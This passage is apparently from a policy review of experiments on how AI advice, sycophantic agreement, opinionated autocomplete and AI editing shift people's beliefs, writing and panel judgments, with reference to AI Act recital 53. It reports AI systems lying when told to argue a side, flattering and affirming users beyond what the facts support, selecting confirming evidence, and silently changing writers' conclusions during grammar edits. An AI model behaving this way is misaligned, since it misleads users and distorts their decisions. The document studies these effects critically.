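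The human advisors were amateurs, not knowledgeable colleagues. They had found the questions hard themselves, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when they were defending the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. This may be why a good record helped the AI but made no clear difference for the human advisors, since an advisor who was right last time is less impressive if her explanation made no sense.

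Jones and colleagues found that advisors were more persuasive when they defended true answers, as they should be if conversation exposes bad arguments, but only under some conditions. They pooled the AI conversations in which the advisor's record could not distort the comparison. In these, true answers were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones among people who had been 90% confident in their own answer, but only about one point more persuasive among people who had been 50% confident. Most of the advantage came from people who were confident and right, and therefore hard to talk out of their answer. Static hints showed no such advantage. On the last question of the fourth experiment, human advisors succeeded 65% of the time with true claims and 33% with false ones, while the AI succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The AI's smaller difference could be due to chance.

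Conversation helps people defend a correct view they hold firmly, but people mostly ask for advice when they are unsure. Confidence was also a poor guide to who was right, since participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. Participants who rated themselves as experts in the subject were no harder to persuade than others, although those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder.

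These persuasion rates are probably much higher than those in ordinary use. The researchers instructed the AI to argue for a side and allowed it to lie. They also chose hard questions, and participants initially got only about half right, no better than guessing. Nobody earned more for a correct answer, and most participants were students. An ordinary chatbot gives its best answer rather than an assigned one, so it will defend wrong answers less often. But it may defend its own mistakes just as fluently, and a user without feedback has little to check them against.

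### Moral judgments under pressure

People have less reason to defer to an AI on moral questions than on physics, where it may know more than they do, but its reasons might still sway them. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Russia with 165 people in four groups of about 41. Participants judged 18 dilemmas, mostly about whether to sacrifice one person to save five.

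One group answered the dilemmas in a video call with six actors, who all gave the same scripted answers. Two other groups heard recorded messages in a robotic voice, which they believed came from an AI. The messages gave either an answer alone or an answer with a sentence or two of justification. The control group answered without outside influence. In 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answer went against ordinary moral opinion.

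The researchers summarised conformity in an index and state that lower values mean more conformity. The index averaged 1.12 in the group with actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that did not. If lower values do mean more conformity, the AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the six unanimous human actors did, and clearly more than the AI that did not.

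However, Venerina and colleagues' description of the index leaves it unclear whether a low value means conformity. The index measures how far a person's answers are from a set of "predicted" answers. If these are the scripted answers, a low value means conformity. But they write that they took the predicted answers from the control group, which nobody had tried to influence. A low value would then mean that people answered much as the control group did, and the AI that gave no reasons would have changed people's answers most.

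Other evidence from the experiment is mixed. In interviews, people whose AI gave no reasons tended to dismiss it, and one called it "a soulless machine", which fits the researchers' interpretation. But in the group with actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the same people's answers on a private form. If the index uses the written answers, people who gave in aloud but wrote down their own view would have scored close to the control group, which fits the opposite interpretation. The safest conclusion is that adding reasons changed how people responded to the AI. Even if the researchers are right about the direction of the effect, the groups were too small to show that the AI with reasons was as influential as the actors.

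In both AI groups, fewer than 3% of spoken answers differed from the written ones. The researchers infer that the AI's reasons changed people's real opinions, whereas the actors only changed what people said in public. That is possible, but someone who ignored the AI would also have given the same answer aloud and in writing.

### Convincing advisors and unchanged donations

In a donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants decided how they would divide a real lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, they talked it over with GPT-5.5 or another participant, or had no discussion. Nobody told GPT-5.5 what to recommend.

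Participants rated the AI's advice about 0.9 standard deviations more convincing than the human advice, a large difference. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically reliable. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with the AI having any effect between lowering donations by about £10 and raising them by £1, compared with no advice. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the AI made people more generous, and it does not rule out that the AI made them noticeably less generous.

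One likely reason for the small effect is that the AI adapted to the people it advised. When researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested a donation in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisors suggested. It also affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. Most people gave roughly what they had planned, and the amounts they stated before the chat accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in their final donations. A few changed their minds completely, including one person who cut a planned donation by £96 after talking to the AI.

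The AI in the first set of experiments was instructed to disagree with people, and it changed many of their answers. In the donation experiment, average donations barely changed after people talked to an AI that mostly agreed with them. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. For example, the first set used factual questions, while the donation experiment used a personal choice about money. An AI that agrees with people may still influence them by making them more certain of what they already think.

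### AI that takes the user's side in a quarrel

Researchers call it *sycophancy* when an AI agrees with users or flatters them more than the facts warrant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied it in personal conflicts. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. Forum members had judged all of these writers in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

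The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. They instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified for half of the group, and as unreasonable and unjustified for the other half. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been, and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change their behaviour.

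| | Own story, live conversation | Imagined story, one AI response |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of being right, with affirming AI | 25% higher | 62% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, with affirming AI | 10% lower | 28% lower |

The right-hand column comes from a second experiment, in which 804 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single AI response. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts in live conversations with the AI, perhaps because they already had firm views about them. In those conversations, the affirming AI raised people's sense of being right by about one point on the seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by half a point. Participants also rated it better and more trustworthy, and were more willing to use it again. In the final version, published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng and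 colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 people and the same general result.

The main weakness is that both AI versions had instructions to take a side, and no group in these two experiments made its judgments without AI. The affirming AI may have made people more self-righteous, or the critical AI may have made them more apologetic, or both. The experiments show that the side an AI takes affects people's judgments, but not whether people would have been better off without AI.

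Internet forum users tend to be argumentative, so comparing the models with them also makes the models look more sycophantic than a comparison with ordinary people might. The donation experiment avoids this problem by comparing the AI with human advisors in the same kind of chat, and the AI was still much more affirming.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people for several weeks and found that talking to sycophantic AI made them feel good in the moment, but did not make them more intellectually humble or more connected to the people in their lives. When participants could choose, most preferred the sycophantic AI because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

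### When an agreeable AI still changes people's minds

The best evidence that sycophancy doesn't simply entrench people's views comes from an experiment that included a group without AI. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares, how much money to share with a stranger and how much tax someone owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without further help, after talking to a typical chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

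The typical chatbot tended to agree with participants and flatter them, and about 62% of the considerations it raised supported their leaning. Even so, it moved people away from their leanings. Without AI, the final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

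Conlon and Schwardmann think that the chatbot's counterarguments outweighed its agreeableness. Someone who leans towards investing everything has probably already thought of the reasons to do so, so one reason against it that they overlooked can count for more than several familiar reasons in favour. The results on accuracy support this. In decisions with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations after they talked to the typical chatbot. Their certainty rose by about the same amount, and at least some of the increase was justified.

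With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the considerations supported the participant's leaning, and the gap between the two sides stayed about as wide as without AI. People became even more certain than with the typical chatbot, but their accuracy seemed to improve less. So sycophancy mostly cancelled the benefit of the advice, but it did not push people to extremes.

These results are hard to compare with those on personal conflicts. For a decision about investing or taxes, the AI can supply facts the user has overlooked. In a quarrel, it has only the user's account. Cheng and colleagues found that the affirming AI also mentioned the other person and their perspective less often than the critical one did. Affirmation may therefore do more harm in disputes than in the decisions Conlon and Schwardmann tested. The AI has much the same limitation when a benefits official describes a case in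 her own words without giving it the file.

### How agreement creates certainty

An agreeable AI can make even a careful reasoner too certain. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* with a puzzle in which people must work out the rule behind a sequence of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule in their version is "three even numbers", but many people suspect a narrower one, such as "even numbers that rise by two".

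Suppose that someone gives each of these two rules a 50% chance, and that only one in ten sequences of even numbers rises by two. She then sees 8-10-12. If the sequences are random examples of the true rule, this kind of sequence is ten times as likely under the narrow rule, so by Bayes' rule she should now be 91% sure of it. After a second such sequence, she should be 99% sure. But if the AI chose the sequences because they fit her guess, she would have seen the same kind whichever rule was true, so she should still give each rule a 50% chance.

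Batista and Griffiths also prove a more general result. Let d₀ be what a person knew at the start, and suppose that she picks a hypothesis with a probability equal to her belief in it. The AI then generates an example, d₁, from that hypothesis. For any hypothesis h:

average of P(h | d₀, d₁) = P(h | d₀)

The AI's example doesn't change the average belief in each hypothesis across many such people, so the group as a whole learns nothing. But a person who keeps getting examples that fit her own hypothesis becomes more and more certain of it.

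In one experiment, 557 people stated a hypothesis and their confidence in it in each of three rounds, and an AI gave them a new sequence each round.

| How the AI chose the sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
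| No instructions on choosing (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without instructions on how to choose sequences, the model acted much like one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. People found the rule five times as often when the sequences were random. The exact change in confidence with random sequences is uncertain because 16% of that group never gave a final rating. The puzzle is also abstract, and a model may choose examples differently when discussing a benefits claim than when running a number game.

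Praise seems to matter less than the choice of evidence. In a fifth group, the AI was instructed to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, and 11.8% of participants found the rule, no fewer than with the ordinary model. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), an experiment on attitudes to ranked-choice voting, found that one-sided information had a strong effect and a sycophantic tone had a smaller, separate effect. Flattery may still make arguments more effective. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, an AI that flattered people in its first message was more likely to persuade them later, although the flattery was not randomly assigned.

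Telling a system not to flatter is easier than checking whether it picks evidence fairly, which matters for regulation. A checking tool could use a neutral tone and still link an official's refusal only to the documents that support it.

### Why counting reversed decisions misses this effect

Counting how often officials reverse a decision after using an AI captures almost none of the influence the AI has by agreeing with them. If an official is 65% sure that a refusal is correct and becomes 90% sure after an AI agrees with her, her decision is still a refusal, so the count misses the 25-point rise in her confidence.

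The extra confidence is harmful if the AI's agreement contained no new information. Suppose that refusals like this one are correct 65% of the time, as she first thought. Her average squared error, a common measure of accuracy for probabilities, is 0.23 at 65% confidence and 0.29 at 90%. Her judgments have become less accurate although none of her decisions has changed. She may also be less willing to look for missing documents or to take an appeal seriously, just as people in the conflict experiments were less willing to apologise when the AI took their side.

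An AI that only agrees with people can affect outcomes by keeping them from changing their minds, although it seems to have no material influence in the sense of recital 53 of the AI Act, because the decision stays the same. In an experiment in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with a chatbot's help. A less sycophantic chatbot turned more of their wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones than a more sycophantic one did.

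Suppose 100 officials have each wrongly refused a family's claim for benefits, and ten of them would notice the mistake on a second look. If an agreeable AI reassures six of those ten, only four refusals are reversed. An auditor who counts reversals would miss the six families who lost their benefits because of the AI. The auditor would find only four changes, all of them improvements, and might conclude that the AI's influence is small but beneficial.

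## AI that suggests or edits a writer's words

An AI system can also influence people through the text it helps them write. It may suggest the end of a sentence while they type, or return a smoother version of a finished paragraph. Recital 53 of the AI Act describes polishing a finished draft as low-risk, and some publishers take a similar view by not requiring authors to disclose AI copy-editing.

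This kind of help can change what a text says, what its writer believes, or both. Suppose the benefits official drafts a letter saying that the household's income "probably" exceeds the limit. She asks an AI to polish it and doesn't notice that the AI has deleted "probably", so the letter now states this with more certainty than she has. If an autocomplete tool kept suggesting reasons for a refusal, she might reject every suggestion and send the letter she meant to write, yet end up more confident that the refusal is right. Only a change in her own opinion counts as a shift in her judgment, but the claimant and anyone who hears an appeal see just the letter.

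### Autocomplete with an opinion

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues started this line of research with the experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. In the other two, the language model GPT-3 suggested how to continue whenever writers paused, and they could accept its suggestion word by word. Without telling participants, the researchers had instructed the model to argue that social media is good for society in one of these groups and bad in the other.

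Participants who wrote with the AI were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side. Their opinions shifted too. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had written with the AI that favoured social media said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Haste explains part of the change in the texts, since people who finished quickly leaned furthest toward the AI's side. But even those who spent four to six minutes leaned noticeably toward it, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

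Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had thought beforehand, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound by it. The recalled opinions leaned toward the AI's side by 0.14 standard deviations, so some people seem to have misremembered their earlier opinion as closer to their new one.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with two preregistered experiments (hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance) on 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the larger experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests, and some of them saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured such tests. Afterwards, the people who saw these suggestions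 held opinions nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than people who had written alone.

To compare this with the research on advice, suppose the AI's position was 5 and someone who would otherwise have answered 3 answered 3.5. The AI's weight of advice would be 0.25, below the average of 0.39 for numerical advice. But people in the advice studies knew they were getting advice, while these people were only writing an essay.

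In the other experiment, researchers supplied the missing baseline by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, genetically modified organisms, fracking or voting rights for felons. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and modified organisms and conservative on fracking and felons' voting rights, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. People moved from their earlier opinions toward the AI's side, while the control group did not.

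These experiments show what a slanted writing tool can do, but not how much ordinary tools change people's judgments, because the researchers made the slant much more consistent than it would normally be. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the complete sentences suggested by GPT-3 supported the intended side. The researchers also measured only short-term effects, so the shifts may have faded within days.

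### People did not notice, and warnings did not help

Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were one-sided. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% noticed the imbalance when the AI supported their own view, compared with 30% when it contradicted their view. Even when the AI contradicted them, more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Only a fifth to a third of participants thought the AI had inspired or changed their argument. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also found that most participants were unaware of the bias and its influence.

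In the experiment with four topics, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, which suggests that ignorance of the bias was not the problem. The result surprised the researchers, because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

One possible reason is that people can reject a specific false claim, whereas a slanted suggestion may be true, for example that tests let universities compare applicants from different schools. Someone who knows the tool is biased still has no reason to dismiss that point, and the warning does not supply the arguments the tool left out. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that warnings might need to appear alongside the suggestions to work, but the experiments did not test this.

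### Whether people adopt views because they have written them

Williams-Ceci and colleagues began with an older finding from psychology that getting people to write in favour of a position can move their opinions toward it. One explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about having written something they do not believe, so they adjust the belief. Another is that they infer what they think from what they have written, as a stranger would. A third is that writing about one side keeps its arguments fresh in their minds when they are asked for their opinion.

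All three explanations depend on the act of writing, so the researchers had to test whether people were just learning new arguments. In the experiment on standardised tests, a third group read a static list of the AI's arguments before writing without AI. Their opinions shifted less than those of people who had used autocomplete, so the information alone does not account for the whole effect.

This is weaker evidence for the role of writing than it may seem, because autocomplete differs from a list in other ways. Its suggestions keep appearing as the person forms her argument, and each one continues her own sentence. She may pay more attention to them than to a list she read once, or find them more convincing because they fit what she has just said. The preprint of *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* attributed part of the influence to people putting the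 biased views into their own writing. The published abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints, concludes only that easier access to the biased information does not fully explain the effect. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to pinpoint a mechanism.

About 30% of the participants with autocomplete accepted no suggestions, and according to Dolan their opinions shifted too. Williams-Ceci's own comment, however, was that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants, which might refer only to the average of the whole group. If Dolan is right, pre-existing differences between people probably don't explain the result. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the AI accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accept none should start out further from its position than the control group.

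Writers can also take up an AI's idea without accepting its words. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions with an opinionated AI. Writers often stopped to evaluate a suggestion before they had worked out their own ideas, and then developed the topic it raised. Topics that appeared in the suggestions were much more likely to appear in the essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control, because they could always edit the result.

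Part of this link probably runs from the writer to the AI, because the AI continues whatever the writer has typed. A person who is about to discuss bullying may prompt a suggestion about bullying. To test the mechanism more cleanly, researchers could show people the same suggestions in a replay of someone else's session, so that they read everything at the same pace but write nothing.

The answer matters for the exemption rules because an AI that only comments on a draft, without offering wording, should have less of this kind of influence if people have to write a view before they adopt it. But if seeing one-sided arguments at the right moment is enough, its comments could have the same effect as autocomplete.

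### Essays that take no side

In the autocomplete experiments, researchers had told the models to argue for a position. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied what happens to people's texts when nobody tells the AI which side to take. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. The other 45 wrote without AI.

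The researchers then split the people with access to the model by how much of their text came from it. The 27 heavy users estimated that the model had written at least 40% of their essay. The share of essays that took no clear side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase. If 40% of the control group's essays had been neutral, the figure for heavy users would be about 68%, or 18 of 27 essays instead of the expected 11.

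The study cannot show that the AI talked people out of having an opinion, because access to the AI was random but people chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness may be happy to let an AI write the essay, and would perhaps have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but the 68.9% comes from the heavy users alone.

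Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the AI-written essays failed to express people's actual opinions, but their questionnaires did not record participants' views on money and happiness beforehand, so nobody can check an essay against its author's view. The heavy users reported that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who had written without AI.

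### Edits that change a conclusion

Abdulhai and colleagues also examined AI that only edits a draft a person has finished, a use much closer to the exemption rules. They used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had revised their drafts after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with instructions that ranged from correcting grammar to expanding the essay.

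To measure changes in meaning, the researchers used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. The students' revisions changed these numbers slightly and in many different ways, while the models' revisions changed them more and mostly in the same way, even when the models were told to make minimal changes or to edit for grammar.

The instructions make this less damning. The prompt for "minimal" edits contained an instruction to rewrite the essay at a similar word count but none to keep the changes small, so a thorough rewrite was a reasonable response. The prompt for grammar edits did call for grammar edits, but in the main analysis the model also received the expert's comments, some of which were about claims and evidence. GPT-5 mini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.013 on one version of the measure when it got only the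 draft, and by 0.042 when it also got the comments. Much of the change therefore seems to come from the model acting on the comments, which the students had also received.

Distance is also a poor guide to whether a conclusion has changed, since deleting a single "not" reverses a text's claim but hardly changes its distance. Reading the essays is more informative. One student argued that self-driving cars are dangerous, easy to hack and too expensive, and the table compares how different versions of this essay end.

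| Version | Verdict on self-driving cars | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Student's draft | "more of a hindrance to society than a help" | Improve ordinary cars and educate drivers |
| Student's own revision | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| GPT-5 mini, grammar edit | "likely to be more of a hindrance than a help in the near term" | The same, while testing of self-driving cars continues |
| GPT-5 mini, "minimal" edit | "serious trade-offs", with real benefits for some groups | Improve ordinary cars and education rather than rush to replace them |
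| GPT-5 mini, general revision | The risks "outweigh the advantages" | Slow down deployment and improve safety and accessible transport |

The student had weighed the benefits and found them too small, but the "minimal" edit says only that there are benefits and risks, without saying which are greater. A reader might not notice the change because the edited essay's recommendation is still close to hers. The edit also weakened her claim at the start of the essay that current tests were "proving" the danger greater than the convenience was worth. The new version says that early results "suggest" the convenience may not outweigh the risks.

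The grammar edit kept the student's verdict but limited it to the near term and added an endorsement of further testing. No grammatical error required either change. The general revision stayed closer to her conclusion than the "minimal" one did, even though it had the most freedom.

In another essay, a grammar edit by Claude Haiku reversed the reason a student gave for a conclusion. The student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". The edit changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is an argument for the cars. It also removed "perhaps", which made the conclusion firmer even though the reason now contradicted it.

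People also change their conclusions when they revise their own writing. A third student weighed both sides and concluded that she was wary and would not buy a self-driving car. GPT-5 mini's grammar and "minimal" edits both preserved this conclusion. In her own revision, she went further and argued that society should not popularise such cars at all, while the model's general revision supported their continued development. An edit can therefore be faithful to the draft and still differ from what the author would have written. The student chose to take a stronger position, whereas an author who accepts an AI's edits may not know there was a choice to make, and this is the difference that matters for responsibility.

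AI may change a writer's meaning fairly rarely when it is instructed not to. For *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers checked AI rewrites of 282 scientific claims, produced with prompts to preserve the meaning. They agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed. If specialists comparing two versions side by side cannot agree on this, an author who skims a polished text will probably miss some of the changes.

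### Clearer texts and stronger opinions

The largest study of edited opinions found a change in the opposite direction from that in the neutral essays. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults about political proposals such as mandatory COVID vaccination. Participants each wrote a paragraph explaining their opinion. An AI then produced another version from their rating of the proposal, their notes or the paragraph itself, and they could edit this version until it reflected their opinion. Separate readers rated the paragraphs without knowing AI was involved.

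On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. The distortions were largest when the AI had only a rating to work from, and roughly half as large on average when it had the full paragraph to rewrite or improve.

Writers could have prevented this by editing the AI paragraphs, but they edited only 23% of them, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. About half of the time, they explained this preference by saying that the AI version expressed their opinion better. Yet most of them disliked the idea of an AI making them seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a notice that AI tends to do this. The notices had no reliable effect on how often writers edited or preferred the AI's text, consistent with the failure of warnings about biased autocomplete.

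The effect is also hard to remove from the AI itself. Instructing it to preserve the writer's position did not reliably help. Röttger and colleagues then had the AI produce several versions and automatically selected the one expected to distort the position least. This cut the added extremity by 55%, but the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%, and the texts lost about a quarter of the clarity that the AI had added. Readers tended to see clear and confident writers as more extreme, so improving the style can change the opinion people read into a text. This is a problem for recital 53, which treats a more professional tone as leaving the substance unchanged.

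It is unclear why AI made political paragraphs more extreme and essays about money more neutral. The AI in the British study was always given the writer's position and had to express it, while many heavy users in the American study asked for general paragraphs on the question. A model may strengthen a position it is given but hedge when it has none. But GPT-5 mini softened the essay against self-driving cars even though the student's position was plain, so this can't fully explain the difference. An official who has an AI edit her reasons cannot predict from these studies whether it will make them firmer or weaker.

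### People who used the AI only for information or criticism

One result from the essays about money clearly supports the exemption rules. Of the 55 people with access to the AI, 28 used it mainly to look things up or get comments on a draft, and 12 refused to let it write any of their essay. On the map of meanings, the 28 people's essays covered much the same area as the control group's, while the heavy users' essays formed a separate cluster. The 28 also felt about as creative as the control group and recognised their own voice in their essays. Abdulhai and colleagues take this as evidence that some ways of using AI for writing don't distort the text.

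This result fits the view that a critic leaves the writer to decide what to say. It also agrees with the trial at the machine learning conference, where comments led reviewers to revise their text but had no detectable effect on average scores. That trial is the stronger study because it was far larger and randomly assigned the comments. Together, the two studies suggest that people who get comments on their own writing mostly end up with texts similar to what they would have written without the comments.

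However, the essay study is a weak test of that idea, because the 28 people chose to use the AI this way. They may have been confident writers or had firm opinions, which would have made them harder to influence whatever the AI did. To learn how an AI that only comments affects other people, researchers would have to assign people to use one. Some of the 28 may also have included AI text in their essays, since the group covered everyone who put the AI's share below 40%, and the questionnaire's 20-point steps allowed an answer of 20%.

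With so few people, the study could also have missed a substantial effect. If 40% of essays in both groups were neutral, the margin of error for the difference between groups of 28 and 45 people would be about 23 percentage points either way. Even identical averages would not show that individuals kept their positions. If the AI's comments moved four of the 28 from "yes" to "no" and four from "no" to "yes", the overall shares would stay the same although more than a quarter of the group had changed sides.

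Some transcripts that Abdulhai and colleagues published show how this could happen. One person asked the AI how money leads to happiness and got a list of ways. The person's essay argues that money can lead to happiness because it pays for basic needs, enables experiences and brings freedom, three reasons that appear in the same order on the AI's list. Abdulhai and colleagues classify this as looking up information. But the question already assumed that money leads to happiness, so the AI may have supplied only the arguments and not the opinion.

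Another person asked how to make a draft clearer. The AI proposed a new ending, in which the real question is whether financial stability is essential for happiness, and the finished essay ends in almost the same words. The published transcript cuts off the draft before its ending, so the writer may have already had a similar ending in mind. A third person submitted an essay arguing that money does not bring happiness, received several paragraphs of agreement, and changed nothing. Given the evidence about agreeable AI, that writer may have become more certain, but comparing the essays would not show it.

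AI comments can lead to a good deal of rewriting even when the writer makes all the changes. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised their own drafts after feedback from an AI. The average amount of revision ranged from 0.19 to 0.27 across groups whose AIs behaved differently, on a scale from 0 (identical text) to 1 (completely different text). The writing improved by about 0.3 points out of 5. Revising a draft that much could leave its argument intact or reverse it. To find out which, researchers would have to ask writers for their opinions before and after, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did for autocomplete.

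## One AI advising many people

The exemption rules are based on the assumption that an AI with little effect on each decision also has little effect across thousands of users. Most experiments so far have followed one person at a time, so they cannot test this. The assumption matters most where an institution combines several people's judgments, such as when a panel scores an applicant or four reviewers rate a paper. Panels are accurate largely because their members make different mistakes. If all the members consult the same AI, each may become more accurate, but they also start to make the same mistake.

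### How better judges can form a worse panel

Suppose that n judges estimate the same quantity, and the panel's answer is their average. All of them see the same advice from one AI and give it the same weight w:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × advice

When the panel averages these estimates, the judges' own errors partly cancel, which divides their error variance by n. The AI's error does not cancel, because every judge has moved toward the same number. With V again for the error variance, the panel's average squared error is:

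panel error = (1 − w)² V(judge) / n + w² V(advisor)

In a hypothetical panel of 25 judges with independent errors, each judge has an error variance of 100, or a typical miss of 10 points. The AI advising them all has an error variance of 36, or a typical miss of 6 points. If the judges give its advice a weight of 0.37, the average for a neutrally described advisor, each judge's error variance falls from 100 to 44.6. But the error variance of the panel's average estimate rises from 4 to 6.5, and the AI's error accounts for 4.9 of the 6.5.

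| Advice to the 25 judges | Error of each judge | Error of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 4.0 |
| One shared AI, weight 0.37 | 44.6 | 6.5 |
| A separate advisor for each judge, weight 0.37 | 44.6 | 1.8 |
| One shared AI, weight 0.74 | 26.5 | 20.0 |
| One shared AI, weight 0.10 | 81.4 | 3.6 |

If each judge had her own advisor, equally accurate but with independent errors, the panel would do better than without advice, so the harm comes from sharing one advisor. A judge who wants to maximize her own accuracy should give this AI a weight of 0.74, but the best weight for the panel is only 0.10. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper on forecasting, describes the same conflict. Because the AI's advice is valuable to each expert, its opinion can be overrepresented in the experts' average.

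According to *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023), a group gains from a shared aid only when its members' average error falls by more than the diversity of their estimates. In the example, the average error falls by 55.4, but diversity (the average squared distance from the panel's own answer) falls by 57.9, so the panel's error rises by 2.5.

With the other numbers unchanged, the AI helps the panel if any one of these conditions holds:

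- The AI's error variance is below about 17.6, a typical miss of 4.2 points.
- The panel has 12 members or fewer.
- The judges give the advice a weight below 0.2.

The error of a hiring panel of three would therefore fall from 33.3 to 18.2. The loss affects larger groups, such as crowds of forecasters. At a weight of 0.37, their error could never fall below 4.9, however many people joined.

Institutions also rely on people making independent mistakes even when they don't average people's judgments. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 10% of valid claims, every refused claimant appeals, and a second official with independent errors decides the appeal. Only 1% of valid claims are then refused twice. If both officials use the same checking software, each might wrongly refuse only 6% of valid claims. But if the second official repeats half of the first one's mistakes, 3% of valid claims are refused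 twice.

### When the judges already share mistakes

The panel example assumes that nobody is biased, that all judges give the advice the same weight, and that all errors are independent, both among the judges and between the judges and the AI. Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions, and the result depends heavily on it.

The effect of a shared AI on a panel depends on whether its mistakes differ from the ones the judges already share. Judges with the same training, or who read the same misleading file, will make some of the same mistakes without any AI. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.1, the panel of 25 starts with an error of 13.6 instead of 4. An AI whose error is unrelated to theirs would reduce this to 10.3. Such an AI would help even if the correlation among the judges were only 0.05. But if the AI also makes the judges' common mistake, and its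 total error variance is still 36, the panel's error rises from 13.6 to 15.0.

Berger and colleagues also used the yes-or-no decisions they analysed to simulate a procedure in which a person and an AI decide independently and a second person breaks ties. This procedure was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person chose the right answer only 47% of the time. Cases the AI gets wrong apparently tend to be hard for people too.

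People can also mistake shared evidence for independent confirmation. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) models a worker who combines her own evidence with an AI's recommendation. If she ignores the overlap between them, she counts the shared evidence twice, and a more capable AI can then make her less accurate. A benefits official could make this mistake when she and the software have read the same incomplete set of payslips.

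### Whether different AI systems make different mistakes

An institution could try to restore independence by giving its staff different AI systems. Suppose each of three equally accurate AIs advises about a third of the judges in the panel of 25. If the AIs' errors are independent, the panel's error is 3.2, which is lower than without AI, but it rises to 5.8 if the AIs' errors have a correlation of 0.77.

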